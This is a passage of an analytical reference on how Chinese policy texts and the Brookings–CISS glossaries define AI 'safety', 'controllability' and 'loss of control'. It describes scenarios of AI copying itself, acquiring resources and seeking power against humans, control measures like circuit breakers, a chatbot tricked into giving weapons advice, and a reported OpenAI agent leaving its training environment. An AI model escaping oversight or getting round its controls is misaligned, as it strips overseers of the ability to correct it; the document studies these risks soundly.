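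The Party's own explanations emphasized different concerns. Sheehan found an official explainer that mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a *People's Daily* article that called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Ng describes study materials, co-edited by Xi, that group AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The materials also refer approvingly to the EU's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. The praise for the summits suggests that the editors had more than censorship in mind.

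In spring 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reported that the clause had not yet produced substantive results. That October, fifteen months after the plenum, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The specialist newsletter AI Safety in China translated part of it as a promise of better "safety/security oversight", still using both English words for anquan rather than choosing one.

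### The Politburo and the Minister of State Security

Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, both used the slogan 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, kekao, kekong), "anquan, reliable, controllable", when discussing AI in April 2025. Chen used it in an essay published in the Party journal *Qiushi* on 15 April, and Xi in an address to a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, on 25 April.

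Chen runs China's civilian intelligence service, whose duties include political security, and most of his essay is about threats such as terrorism, espionage and Taiwanese independence. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he warned that AI could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies are governed. He also accused advanced countries of trying to stop latecomers from catching up. The newsletter takes his use of the slogan as a hint that he worries about losing control of AI. A stock phrase seems weak evidence for that. Since he complains of a foreign blockade, he may mean sovereign control over technology when he writes "controllable".

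In the official account of the Politburo session, Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The account never mentions ideology or political security. It uses kekong in both senses, first for chips and basic software that don't depend on foreigners and later for AI itself.

*Forum*, by Webster, Loke and others, is a collection of short commentaries on the DigiChina site in which specialists disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed, and noted that the account mentions neither language models nor artificial general intelligence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI observed that Xi named no concrete danger. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed,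 that the Politburo had discussed risks from the most advanced systems.

ChinaTalk pointed out that Xi's wording resembled documents that a new Chinese safety body had handed out in Paris that February, which proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI that might cause a catastrophe. But warning and emergency response are also ordinary terms in disaster management, and Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's national emergency plan. Xi's wording supports Sheehan's comparison with industrial disasters better than it supports any claim about misalignment.

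The slogan's English translation has changed, though the Chinese has not. DigiChina used "secure, reliable, and controllable" when translating the account of the previous Politburo session on AI, in 2018. CSIS, a Washington think tank, used "safety, reliability, and controllability" when translating the 2025 account.

A Chinese writer who uses the label "national security" is not necessarily thinking about the Party. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal run by the *People's Daily* that China should put existential risk from AI on its national security agenda. AI Safety in China reports that he later told staff at Alibaba that this risk was more critical than the military risks, and that China and the United States could work on it together. The holistic doctrine is so broad that a scholar who wants officials to take runaway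 AI seriously can easily present it as one more threat to 国家安全 (national security).

### Do English readers imagine a convergence?

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview published by China Media Project, Sheehan said that Party officials who spoke of AI anquan used to mean mostly ideological security, political stability and control of content. He thought that over the previous year they had begun to use the term in a way "more aligned with Western usage", with catastrophic risks in mind. He cautiously called this an "emerging area" where the two countries' scientific communities might be talking about the same thing.

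Writing for China Media Project in 2025, Colville warned against an "imagined convergence" and named Sheehan among those who encouraged it. He also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Three researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute went further in Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, saying that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts regime security above human wellbeing. Most of their evidence, however, is about how the Chinese state uses AI, such as for automated censorship and in courts where AI helps to draft indictments. That doesn't establish what an official means by anquan in a particular document.

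Colville's main example is a December 2024 pledge signed by seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI. They published the pledge, 人工智能安全承诺 (rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo, "AI anquan commitments"), in Chinese and English, and the English version translates "AI anquan" as "AI safety and security". Singer saw the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and international developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen had contributed to the chatbot standard, so they probably understood anquan in the standard's sense, with political security first. He then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and only gave assurances about the government's work for ethnic cultures.

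The shared membership is weaker evidence than Colville suggests. It shows that the companies knew the political rules when they signed, as any company operating in China must, but it can't show that they meant the same thing by the pledge. The signatories' later actions are better evidence, and some of them support his view. Four months after the pledge, Alibaba published a detailed account of its safety work. AI Safety in China, which is generally sympathetic to Chinese safety efforts, found that the account dealt mostly with compliance with Chinese regulations and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

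Sheehan overstated his case when he told Colville that deepfakes fell outside the concept of AI anquan in the new policy documents. He thought the term there referred quite specifically to AI escaping human control and other very large catastrophes. But TC260 published Framework 1.0 that same month with AI anquan in its title, and China Media Project found deepfakes among the framework's main concerns. The term had come to cover new dangers as well as the old ones.

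*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI, quotes Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026. In it, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to prevent "abuses and malicious use". He had named no such dangers in April 2025. Even so, Trivium China, a consultancy, took the main message of the speech to be that China would compete hard in AI while ranking stability above near-term gains.

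### One document, several meanings

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides draw on different texts. Colville uses standards that companies must meet before a launch, in which political content dominates. Sheehan uses plenum documents and scientists' statements, which hardly mention it. Both are right about their own texts, but neither set defines AI anquan.

Some documents contain both meanings. In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that AI might one day compete with humans for control, and also worried about harm to ideological security and to traditional ideas about work, childbirth and education. English readers can't classify such a document as a whole as being about either safety or politics, but they can classify individual clauses if the drafters name the danger.

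Companies also deal with both meanings of anquan. Zhipu AI is listed among the drafters of the February 2024 standard. The following month its chief executive signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists on red lines for advanced AI. In May, as Sheehan records, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at the Seoul summit. When Colville asked Zhipu's chatbot about Taiwan's democratisation in 2025, it replied that no such process existed. There is no evidence here that Zhipu's interest in catastrophic risk was a pretence, or that it reduced the censorship.

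Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found the same range in how three Chinese bodies test AI models. Some of the tests look for answers the government considers harmful to China's image. Others check whether a model could help somebody make dangerous chemicals, much as Western evaluators do. Both can be called anquan testing, so a foreign official who hears that a Chinese model has passed needs to see the questions to know what was tested.

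## What does shikong refer to in Chinese government documents?

In Chinese government documents, shikong (失控, "loss of control") can refer to an AI system that escapes human control, to weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists, or to any danger from AI that is large enough to threaten humanity. Framework 2.0, TC260's September 2025 catalogue of AI risks, covers all three. "Loss of control" appears in its heading on weapons, not in the heading of the passage about a machine that competes with humans for power, where an English reader would expect it.

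SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that TC260 published Framework 2.0 with an English translation at the back, so the committee is responsible for the wording in both languages. Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They point out that TC260 released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. If they are right, the Chinese text shows how officials and experts discuss losing control among themselves, not just what they want foreigners to hear.

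### An AI that competes with humans

The scenario closest to the English idea of loss of control has the heading 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi), "escape from human control". Under it, TC260 says AI might one day make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. A system could then acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, quotes the resulting risk in English as "vying with humanity for control".

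This heading is more exact than shikong because it specifies whose control the AI escapes. 脱离 (tuoli) means to break away from something, and 人类 (renlei) means humanity. TC260 writes only that an AI escaping human control "cannot be excluded" in the future.

TC260 proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with a demand that humans keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation. These measures make sense for a system that still runs on its operator's machines, but they would do much less against one that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is part of the scenario TC260 describes.

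### Weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists

Shikong appears instead in the heading on weapons, which covers missiles as well as nuclear, biological and chemical arms. TC260's English version of the heading speaks of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for making them.

In this passage, the danger begins with developers training models on very broad collections of text, and some of that text may contain the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Extremists or terrorists could combine what a model has learned with what it can look up to find out how to design, make and use a weapon, without the AI disobeying anyone.

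TC260 adds that this would end up "undermining existing control regimes", a phrase that probably explains the heading. Governments already control weapons knowledge and materials through export licences, secrecy rules and treaties. If a chatbot gives out the knowledge, government officials, rather than AI engineers, lose control of it.

Sheehan and Singer quote the heading accurately, but when they discuss it in their own words they write of "CBRN misuse", using the usual English abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then turn to "loss of human control over advanced AI systems" as a separate subject. This is good English practice and makes their article easier to follow. It also means that a reader of the article alone might not notice that TC260 attached the word shikong to the first subject. (The abbreviation changes the list a little as well, because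 TC260's heading includes missiles and doesn't mention radiological weapons.)

Chinese has words for misuse, so a gap in the vocabulary can't explain the heading. A national expert committee used three in a row in *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance principles for the new generation of AI", 2019). The committee asked people to avoid 误用 (wuyong), "mistaken use", and to ban 滥用 (lanyong), "abuse", and 恶用 (eyong), "malicious use". Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, makes a similar distinction. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he uses lanyong for intentional misuse, which he thinks needs legal constraints, and wuyong for accidents, which he would prevent by testing and supervision.

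A year earlier, TC260 itself had classed weapons under misuse. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers them under the English heading "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies" and says that "improper use or abuse" makes weapons easier for non-experts to build. "Dual-use items" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. One of the countermeasures, tracing the "end use" of AI systems, also comes from export control, where sellers have to check what a buyer will do with the goods. The committee was already treating AI as something like a controlled export. In Framework 2.0, it shifted the emphasis from the person who abuses the item to the failure of the controls on it.

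The danger hardly changed between the two versions. But an analyst who searched the English texts for "loss of control" would wrongly conclude that Chinese concern about it had spread to weapons, and one who searched for "misuse" might wrongly conclude that TC260 had become less worried about terrorists.

### The principle of preventing loss of control

Framework 2.0 also adds a fifth general principle, on trustworthy use of AI and 防范失控 (fangfan shikong), "preventing loss of control". Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained it in a commentary. According to Jiang's English summary, the principle is meant to prevent "runaway risks" that could endanger humanity's survival and development, and to ensure that people stay in control of AI.

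The Chinese for "runaway risks" is 失控风险 (shikong fengxian), which puts shikong directly before the word for risk. Translators have struggled with the phrase. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an English article in *Science and Technology Daily*, uses "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development".

"Uncontrollable risks" is a poor translation of 失控风险. In English, an uncontrollable risk is one that nobody can do anything about, such as a large solar storm. The Chinese term means the risk that something will go out of control, and TC260 wrote the principle because it thinks people can prevent that. "Runaway risks" is closer, although "runaway" still describes the risk rather than the thing that goes out of control. "Risks of loss of control" would be the plainest choice, and it would let English readers connect this sentence with the principle's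 title.

No translation settles how much the principle covers. The demand to keep AI under human control suggests that the principle is about systems that copy themselves and seek power. But Hong's examples of the existential risks that the framework had brought into policy included human misuse of AI as well as uncontrolled AI. Sheehan and Singer translate his examples as "using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, or AI evolving uncontrollable behavior".

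A later report from the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises, groups misuse and loss of control in much the same way. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report calls for international consensus on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". This wording is so close to the principle's that the original Chinese is very likely the same. The report's first proposal under this heading is joint restrictions on the use of AI in weapons-related fields, which English-speaking experts would call a measure against misuse. Elsewhere the report does separate the two, mentioning the misuse of AI for weapons and then loss-of-control scenarios as AI approaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

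These texts seem to group dangers first by how bad the outcome would be, and only then, if at all, by whether a person or a machine causes it. TC260's system for grading risks, for example, has five levels, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC, the level depends on the setting in which people use the AI, its intelligence and the scale of its use. None of these factors depends on whether anyone intends harm. An English reader who sees "loss of control" next to "human survival" will naturally think of rogue AI, and will usually be right that this is the main worry. But a Chinese official who offers to cooperate on 失控风险 ("loss-of-control risk") may be thinking of a list of chemistry questions that AI must not answer.

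### What changed between the frameworks

Framework 1.0 already included the escape scenario. TC260 listed it as "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", the last item under "ethical risks", directly after the effect of AI on traditional views of employment and having children. The details were nearly the same as in 2025: AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and attempts to "seize control from humans".

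None of TC260's countermeasures for ethical risks was designed for a runaway system. TC260 told developers to filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. It also told operators in key sectors to have efficient emergency controls, which might help if a system ran out of control.

"Loss of control" also appeared in the English text of Framework 1.0, with an everyday engineering meaning. TC260 used it for systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools that degrade, stop working or go out of control after improper use or an outside attack. The 2024 text put weapons under misuse, used "uncontrollable" for the power-seeking machine, and used "loss of control" for accidents such as car crashes, so its English was easier for a foreign reader than that of its successor.

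Framework 2.0 raised loss of control from a single item in a list to one of five governing principles, and devoted the new appendix and the emergency measures to it. TC260 also moved the escape scenario, in which an AI fights humanity for control, into a new category of "derivative" risks. This category covers the wider effects of AI on society, including lost jobs and the electricity that data centres use. TC260 added it in 2025, as SESEC reports, although Geopolitechs wrongly says the first framework had it too.

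Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In a commentary on the website of the CAC, the internet regulator that guided the work, he said the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He added the framework went beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation", a term for attempts to influence what a population thinks.

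According to Jiang's summary, Wang also said the framework should protect national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". Western writers on AI risk seldom mention social stability and human extinction together, but the Party's security doctrine is broad enough to cover both. Wang's commentary is not a policy decision, but the regulator published it, and nothing in it suggests that he sees human survival and China's stability as separate subjects.

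Sheehan and Singer are more cautious about how much changed. They see a real attempt to deal with large-scale risks before they appear, but they expect control of political content to remain the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. They also say the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". TC260 doesn't put it that way, but the inference is sensible because a system that obeyed nobody wouldn't obey the Party either. An official could write the same sentence out of sincere worry about rogue AI or out of worry about Party rule.

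In Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, TC260 kept the fifth principle under the title 可信应用、防范失控, and the English version translates 防范失控 as "preventing loss of control". In the Chinese preface, TC260 adds a newer idea, that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development as models learn and improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and 掌控 (zhangkong), "grasp and control".

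That sentence refers to a possible loss of control over the course of technical progress, not over a particular system or a body of knowledge. Humanity could lose control in this sense even if every individual model remained under its operator's control. The idea had been circulating among senior Chinese scientists for at least a year. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning warned of loss of control through recursive self-improvement at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April.

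Most of the new practical detail in Framework 3.0, however, concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In the Chinese text, the appendix on managing their risks is about nine pages long, while the one on the principles of trustworthy AI is two. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told 央视新闻 that what agents do online can now affect the physical world, and that this is why TC260 lists their risks separately. For a company that runs agents, keeping control mostly means determining what they may do and who can stop them, which is a very different concern from AI competing with humanity.

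Chinese scientists have also described even more ordinary failures as a loss of control. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Zhang Bo told a conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence. He was surprised that "we have already lost control" while their intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram explains that he was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, though the quotation alone could be mistaken for a much more alarming claim. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, which may be connected to this broad usage.

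### "Controllable" and "under human control"

Chinese officials called for kekong (controllable) technology long before they talked about losing control of AI. The 2019 principles make 安全可控 (anquan kekong) one of eight requirements for responsible AI. The committee ordered the words in the longer version of the slogan differently in its announcement ("anquan, controllable, reliable") and in the principles ("anquan, reliable, controllable"), which suggests that it did not treat them as defined technical terms.

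Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 uses the noun 可控性 (kekongxing), "controllability", in a passage calling for steady improvement in the anquan, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology quotes the passage in *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report", 2024). Controllability here is a quality that engineers can increase by degrees, so calling for more of it doesn't imply that anyone expects a catastrophe.

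Sometimes "controllable" describes something other than an AI system. When the CAC announced Framework 2.0, an official said it would help create a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem", in Geopolitechs' translation. An ecosystem of companies, laboratories and users can be controllable in the sense that regulators can supervise it, so it would be a mistake to read the phrase as evidence of concern about rogue AI.

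"Under human control" is a stronger phrase because it specifies who should be in charge. Xi's initiative calls for AI to remain 始终处于人类控制之下 (shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia), "always under human control". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* records that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited the initiative and repeated this call at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Premier Li Qiang made the same call at the World AI Conference in 2025. The phrase still doesn't specify how AI might escape control or whether the speaker means a chatbot, a drone, a superintelligence or some other kind of AI.

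In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In the English text that MIRI quotes, he also asked for humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and for a guarantee that "autonomous machine killing" would not occur. The Security Council deals with war and peace, so he may have been thinking at least partly of autonomous weapons, which are dangerous even when they work as designed.

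### Xi's Shanghai speech

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It was his first time attending, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The official English text of the speech uses both the mild and the strong vocabulary.

The heading 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, roughly "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure anquan and controllability", uses mild vocabulary. This familiar formula would tell a foreign analyst very little on its own. The notice of Framework 3.0 from 新华网 repeats the heading but omits the stronger term, shikong, which appears in one of the framework's five principles.

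The speech goes further than the heading. In the official English version, Xi says countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing at "a staggering speed". He treats "loss of control" as an event worth preventing, whereas "controllable" describes a product that somebody can manage. His reason, the speed of AI's progress, fits the worry about runaway progress in TC260's later preface better than it fits theft of a weapons recipe.

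Xi then lists measures, from laws to emergency response. Among other purposes, they should "prevent abuses and malicious use" and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He names misuse separately from human control, much as an English-speaking expert would, which makes the speech easier to interpret than the weapons heading in Framework 2.0. "Loss of control" in the Shanghai speech most probably means that AI itself escapes human control. Xi doesn't say which systems might do so or how, and he proposes the same measures for this as for abuse.

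MIRI introduces the quotation by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair inference, since nobody needs measures against something impossible, but it is a little stronger than the speech, in which Xi mentions only the loss of control and not an AI that escapes. The memo's purpose also matters, because MIRI compiled it to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, and some of its other quotations are less closely related to loss of control. For example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, was about reckless competition between countries.

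*The Straits Times* made a similar connection in September, on the day TC260 released Framework 3.0. Researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The newspaper's article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers "have been preparing for some of the same risks". The overlap is only partial. Circuit breakers and human control of final decisions address part of Anthropic's warning, but the Chinese preparations also include removing weapons data from training sets, which addresses a different danger.

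There is evidence that loss of control is not a top official priority. Concordia AI reported that a state-linked think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice, and that its rhetoric on safety had been mostly symbolic. Xi's speech nine months later strengthened that rhetoric, but it doesn't by itself show that the practice has changed.

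Organisations that explain Chinese policy to foreigners often sort risks into English categories. In a September 2026 headline, Concordia AI wrote that China's AI regulator "flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" ("AIxBio" means the use of AI in biology). The headline is clear because it separates the two risks, whereas the Framework 2.0 heading treats the spread of biological weapons knowledge as itself a loss of control.

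The table sets out the main passages. Quotation marks show published English, and the other translations are literal.

| Document | Chinese phrase | English | Who loses control, and of what | Likely sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0, heading on escape | 脱离人类**控制** | escape from human control | humanity, of an AI system | misalignment |
| Framework 2.0, heading on weapons | **失控** | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | governments, of weapons knowledge | misuse |
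| Framework 2.0, fifth principle | **失控**风险 | "runaway risks" or "uncontrollable risks" | not stated | any extreme danger, mainly AI that escapes |
| Framework 3.0, fifth principle | 防范**失控** | "preventing loss of control" | not stated | probably the same as in Framework 2.0 |
| Framework 3.0, preface | 超出人类的预判和**掌控** | beyond what humans can foresee and control | humanity, of the speed and direction of AI progress | self-improving AI |
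| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | **可控**性 | controllability | nobody; it is a quality to improve | general requirement for technology |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | 始终处于人类**控制**之下 | always under human control | nobody, if the demand is met | human authority over AI of any kind |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, 2026, heading | 安全**可控** | "secure and controllable" | nobody; it is a quality to ensure | general requirement for technology |

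## How do Chinese and American experts define loss of control?

Chinese officials use shikong (失控) for several dangers and rarely define it. In January 2026, experts in the Brookings–CISS dialogue published an American and a Chinese definition of "loss of control". Under the American definition, humans lose control when they cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition also covers a system that doesn't do what people intended, so it could include an ordinary malfunction.

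### Why there are two glossaries

Brookings and CISS began their talks on AI and national security in October 2019. Colin Kahl, the former US defence official who leads the American team, said in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the participants at first had no shared definitions of key AI terms, which made it hard to know precisely what the other side thought. Each team therefore wrote its own glossary. The stated aim of the online American glossary (Brookings, 2024) is a precise understanding of "each other's intended meanings".

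The teams published their first terms on 30 August 2024, under nearly the same headings, most of them military. For "meaningful human control", the Americans list three conditions for using a weapon: informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese group points out that the phrase is not an official military term and takes it to mean that a human confirms the critical steps, such as choosing a target and launching a strike. An officer who approves a strike on poor information might therefore meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

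Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese group, used the same term at the webinar to explain that the exercise was valuable for "understanding why we define things differently". Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, seemed to want the two countries to agree on definitions as well. Xiao pointed out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks, and asked why China and the United States couldn't do the same for AI.

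Neither team has agreed to the other's wording, and the Americans warn that even their own definitions are not official. Some people already speak as if the two teams had agreed. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, told the webinar about a "common glossary". Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a *China Daily* report on the event, described a "shared glossary" that gives both countries' experts a common framework.

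The teams turned to risk terms in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each side then defined nine. The nine that Brookings added on 15 March include "catastrophic risk", "AI controllability" and "strategic stability", but not "loss of control". Brookings added that term by itself on 20 January 2026. CISS posted Li Qiang's paper on the term the same day. Li directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law.

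### The definitions side by side

| | American team (Brookings) | Chinese team (CISS) |
|---|---|---|
| When control is lost | when "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" | when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", **or** when humans cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" |
| Causes named | misalignment, or a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication | none |
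| Examples attached | none | AI agents that leave their set course; weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists |
| Harm required | none | none |

The American team introduces its list of causes with "including", so other causes count too. An old AI program running on a server whose password everyone has forgotten would meet the definition, even if it did no harm. This is a little surprising, because the same glossary uses exact thresholds of harm to define a catastrophic risk, as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable.

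The Chinese definition joins its two conditions with 或者 (huozhe), accurately translated as "or", so meeting either one is enough. Suppose a translation program keeps translating "left" as "right". Its owner can see the mistake and switch the program off, so nobody has lost control in the American sense. But the program has failed to operate as people intended, so on a literal reading of the Chinese definition it is out of control.

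The Chinese group's 2024 glossary had treated these problems separately. It defines "reliability" as a system consistently working towards its intended goals, and "controllability" as humans being able to direct, supervise, interrupt or terminate it. Li belonged to the group that wrote those entries. Under Li's later definition, a failure of either kind is a loss of control.

The American team distinguishes unintended behavior from loss of control. Its entry on "AI governability", which it took from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, assumes that systems will sometimes behave in unintended ways and requires that people can then "disengage or deactivate" them. A system that misbehaves therefore still counts as governable if people can switch it off.

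The definitions also differ in how they combine oversight with the power to act. Let *G* mean that the system follows its intended goals, *D* that humans can direct it, *O* that they can oversee it and *I* that they can intervene. Read strictly, the definitions are:

- American: control is lost if ¬*D* ∧ ¬*O* (humans can neither direct nor oversee the system).
- Chinese: control is lost if ¬*G* ∨ ¬(*O* ∧ *I*), which is the same as ¬*G* ∨ ¬*O* ∨ ¬*I* (any one failure is enough).

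Engineers who can watch everything an AI system does but can't stop it have lost control under the Chinese definition, but not under the strict American one, because they can still oversee the system. The American team is very unlikely to have intended that result. It may count the power to step in as part of overseeing, or it may have meant that losing either ability is enough, but the wording doesn't make clear which.

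### How Li reaches the Chinese definition

Li found no definition of shikong for AI in Chinese literature, so Li started with control in general. Li draws on a dictionary and a work on military command to describe control as being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds. Control in this sense requires accurate assessment and the ability to make corrections, and anything short of it is shikong.

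This method tends to produce broad definitions, because it leaves nothing between having control and losing it. The American glossary defines "AI controllability" as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" a system's decisions and output. Under this method, every large language model would already be out of control, because nobody fully understands how these models reach their answers. Li may not want such a sharp division, since the paper ends with a diagram with a scale from "loss of control" to "absolute control".

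Li also distinguishes two dimensions of shikong. In one, a thing cannot work according to established rules or human wishes. In the other, humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. Together, they cover both the Chinese and the English way of describing a car that skids. In the Chinese text, the "thing" may be a person or a machine, while the English version refers only to "a system".

The weapons example is harder to explain. Li quotes the passage from Framework 2.0 about terrorists who learn from AI how to make weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot that helps them may be working as its makers built it, and the makers may be able to read every word, so neither of Li's conditions clearly applies. Li still treats misuse as part of the subject, and the paper's measures against loss of control include tighter rules on what people use AI for, "so as to prevent misuse".

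Tsinghua CISS translates 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi), the framework's heading on AI that escapes human control, as "loss of human control". This makes the English harder to follow because the heading on instructions for making weapons uses almost the same phrase, although the two headings differ in Chinese.

Li's last suggestion is to adapt two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does, replacing the armed group with "the AI system". A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question.

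A company that builds an AI agent, gives it tools and plans its work would probably have overall control of it, but would have effective control only over the steps it had specifically ordered. People use agents to avoid ordering every step, so an agent could be outside effective control for most of the day while doing what the company hoped. The effective control test might help a court decide who should pay for damage, but using it to warn of danger would produce constant false alarms.

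### Four test cases

Neither team has published worked examples. The results below are this reference's own reading of the two definitions, taken literally.

| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong answers | not a loss of control | loss of control |
| An agent copies itself to outside servers against its operator's wishes | loss of control once nobody can direct or oversee the copies | loss of control as soon as it departs from its task |
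| A terrorist obtains weapons advice from a chatbot | not a loss of control | loss of control, because Li gives it as an example |
| A model produces banned political content | not a loss of control | loss of control |

Li can't have meant the definition to cover every wrong answer. TC260's chatbot standard accepts up to one bad test answer in ten, so under that reading a chatbot could be out of control in a tenth of its test answers and still pass. Li's own examples are much more serious, such as agents that cause "unpredictable physical consequences". A sensible reader will assume that the malfunction has to be serious, but the definition sets no threshold, and a Chinese engineer and an American diplomat might choose very different ones.

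The two sides come closest to agreeing on agents that copy themselves. The American team names self-replication, though the ability to copy itself isn't enough if the operator can still find the copies and shut them down. The two sides still disagree about when control is lost. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its training environment. Under the Chinese definition, control was lost when the agent left its intended task. An American expert could reply that this was a near miss, because humans were overseeing the agent for nearly the whole time and did stop it.

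A chatbot that gives a terrorist weapons advice is under human direction, so the American definition doesn't apply unless "humans" means only the developer or the authorities. If the developer trained the model to refuse and the terrorist tricked it, the model has departed from its intended objectives, so the Chinese definition applies even without Li's example.

The Chinese experts don't always call terrorists' use of AI shikong ("loss of control"), however. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published a collection on terrorists and other non-state groups, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"). Its title uses 滥用 (lanyong, "misuse"), as does the title of Li's own chapter. Three months later, in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao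 listed loss of control over advanced systems as a technical risk and terrorists' use of AI as an application risk, which is much the same division as the usual English one. An American who hears "loss of control" from a member of the CISS team therefore can't assume either way whether it includes terrorists' use of AI.

Xiao's chapter in the March collection suggests why the terrorist case is difficult. Xiao writes that experts still disagree about whether to judge a risk by somebody's intentions or by its effects on the whole system, and connects this disagreement with the difference between "AI safety" and "AI security". To express that difference in Chinese, Xiao has to write 人工智能安全 (rengong zhineng anquan) for "AI safety" and 人工智能安全化 (rengong zhineng anquanhua), literally "AI securitisation", for "AI security".

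Banned political content counts as loss of control under the Chinese definition because Chinese rules oblige a company to keep it out of its chatbot's answers, so an answer that contains it departs from what the company intended. Li never mentions ideology or political content, and the same reasoning would apply to a bank's chatbot that recommended a rival bank. The phrase "human-intended objectives" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose intentions count. The American definition also doesn't specify which humans must be able to direct the system, but a company that can still filter or retrain its model has clearly not lost control of it.

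### English speakers disagree too

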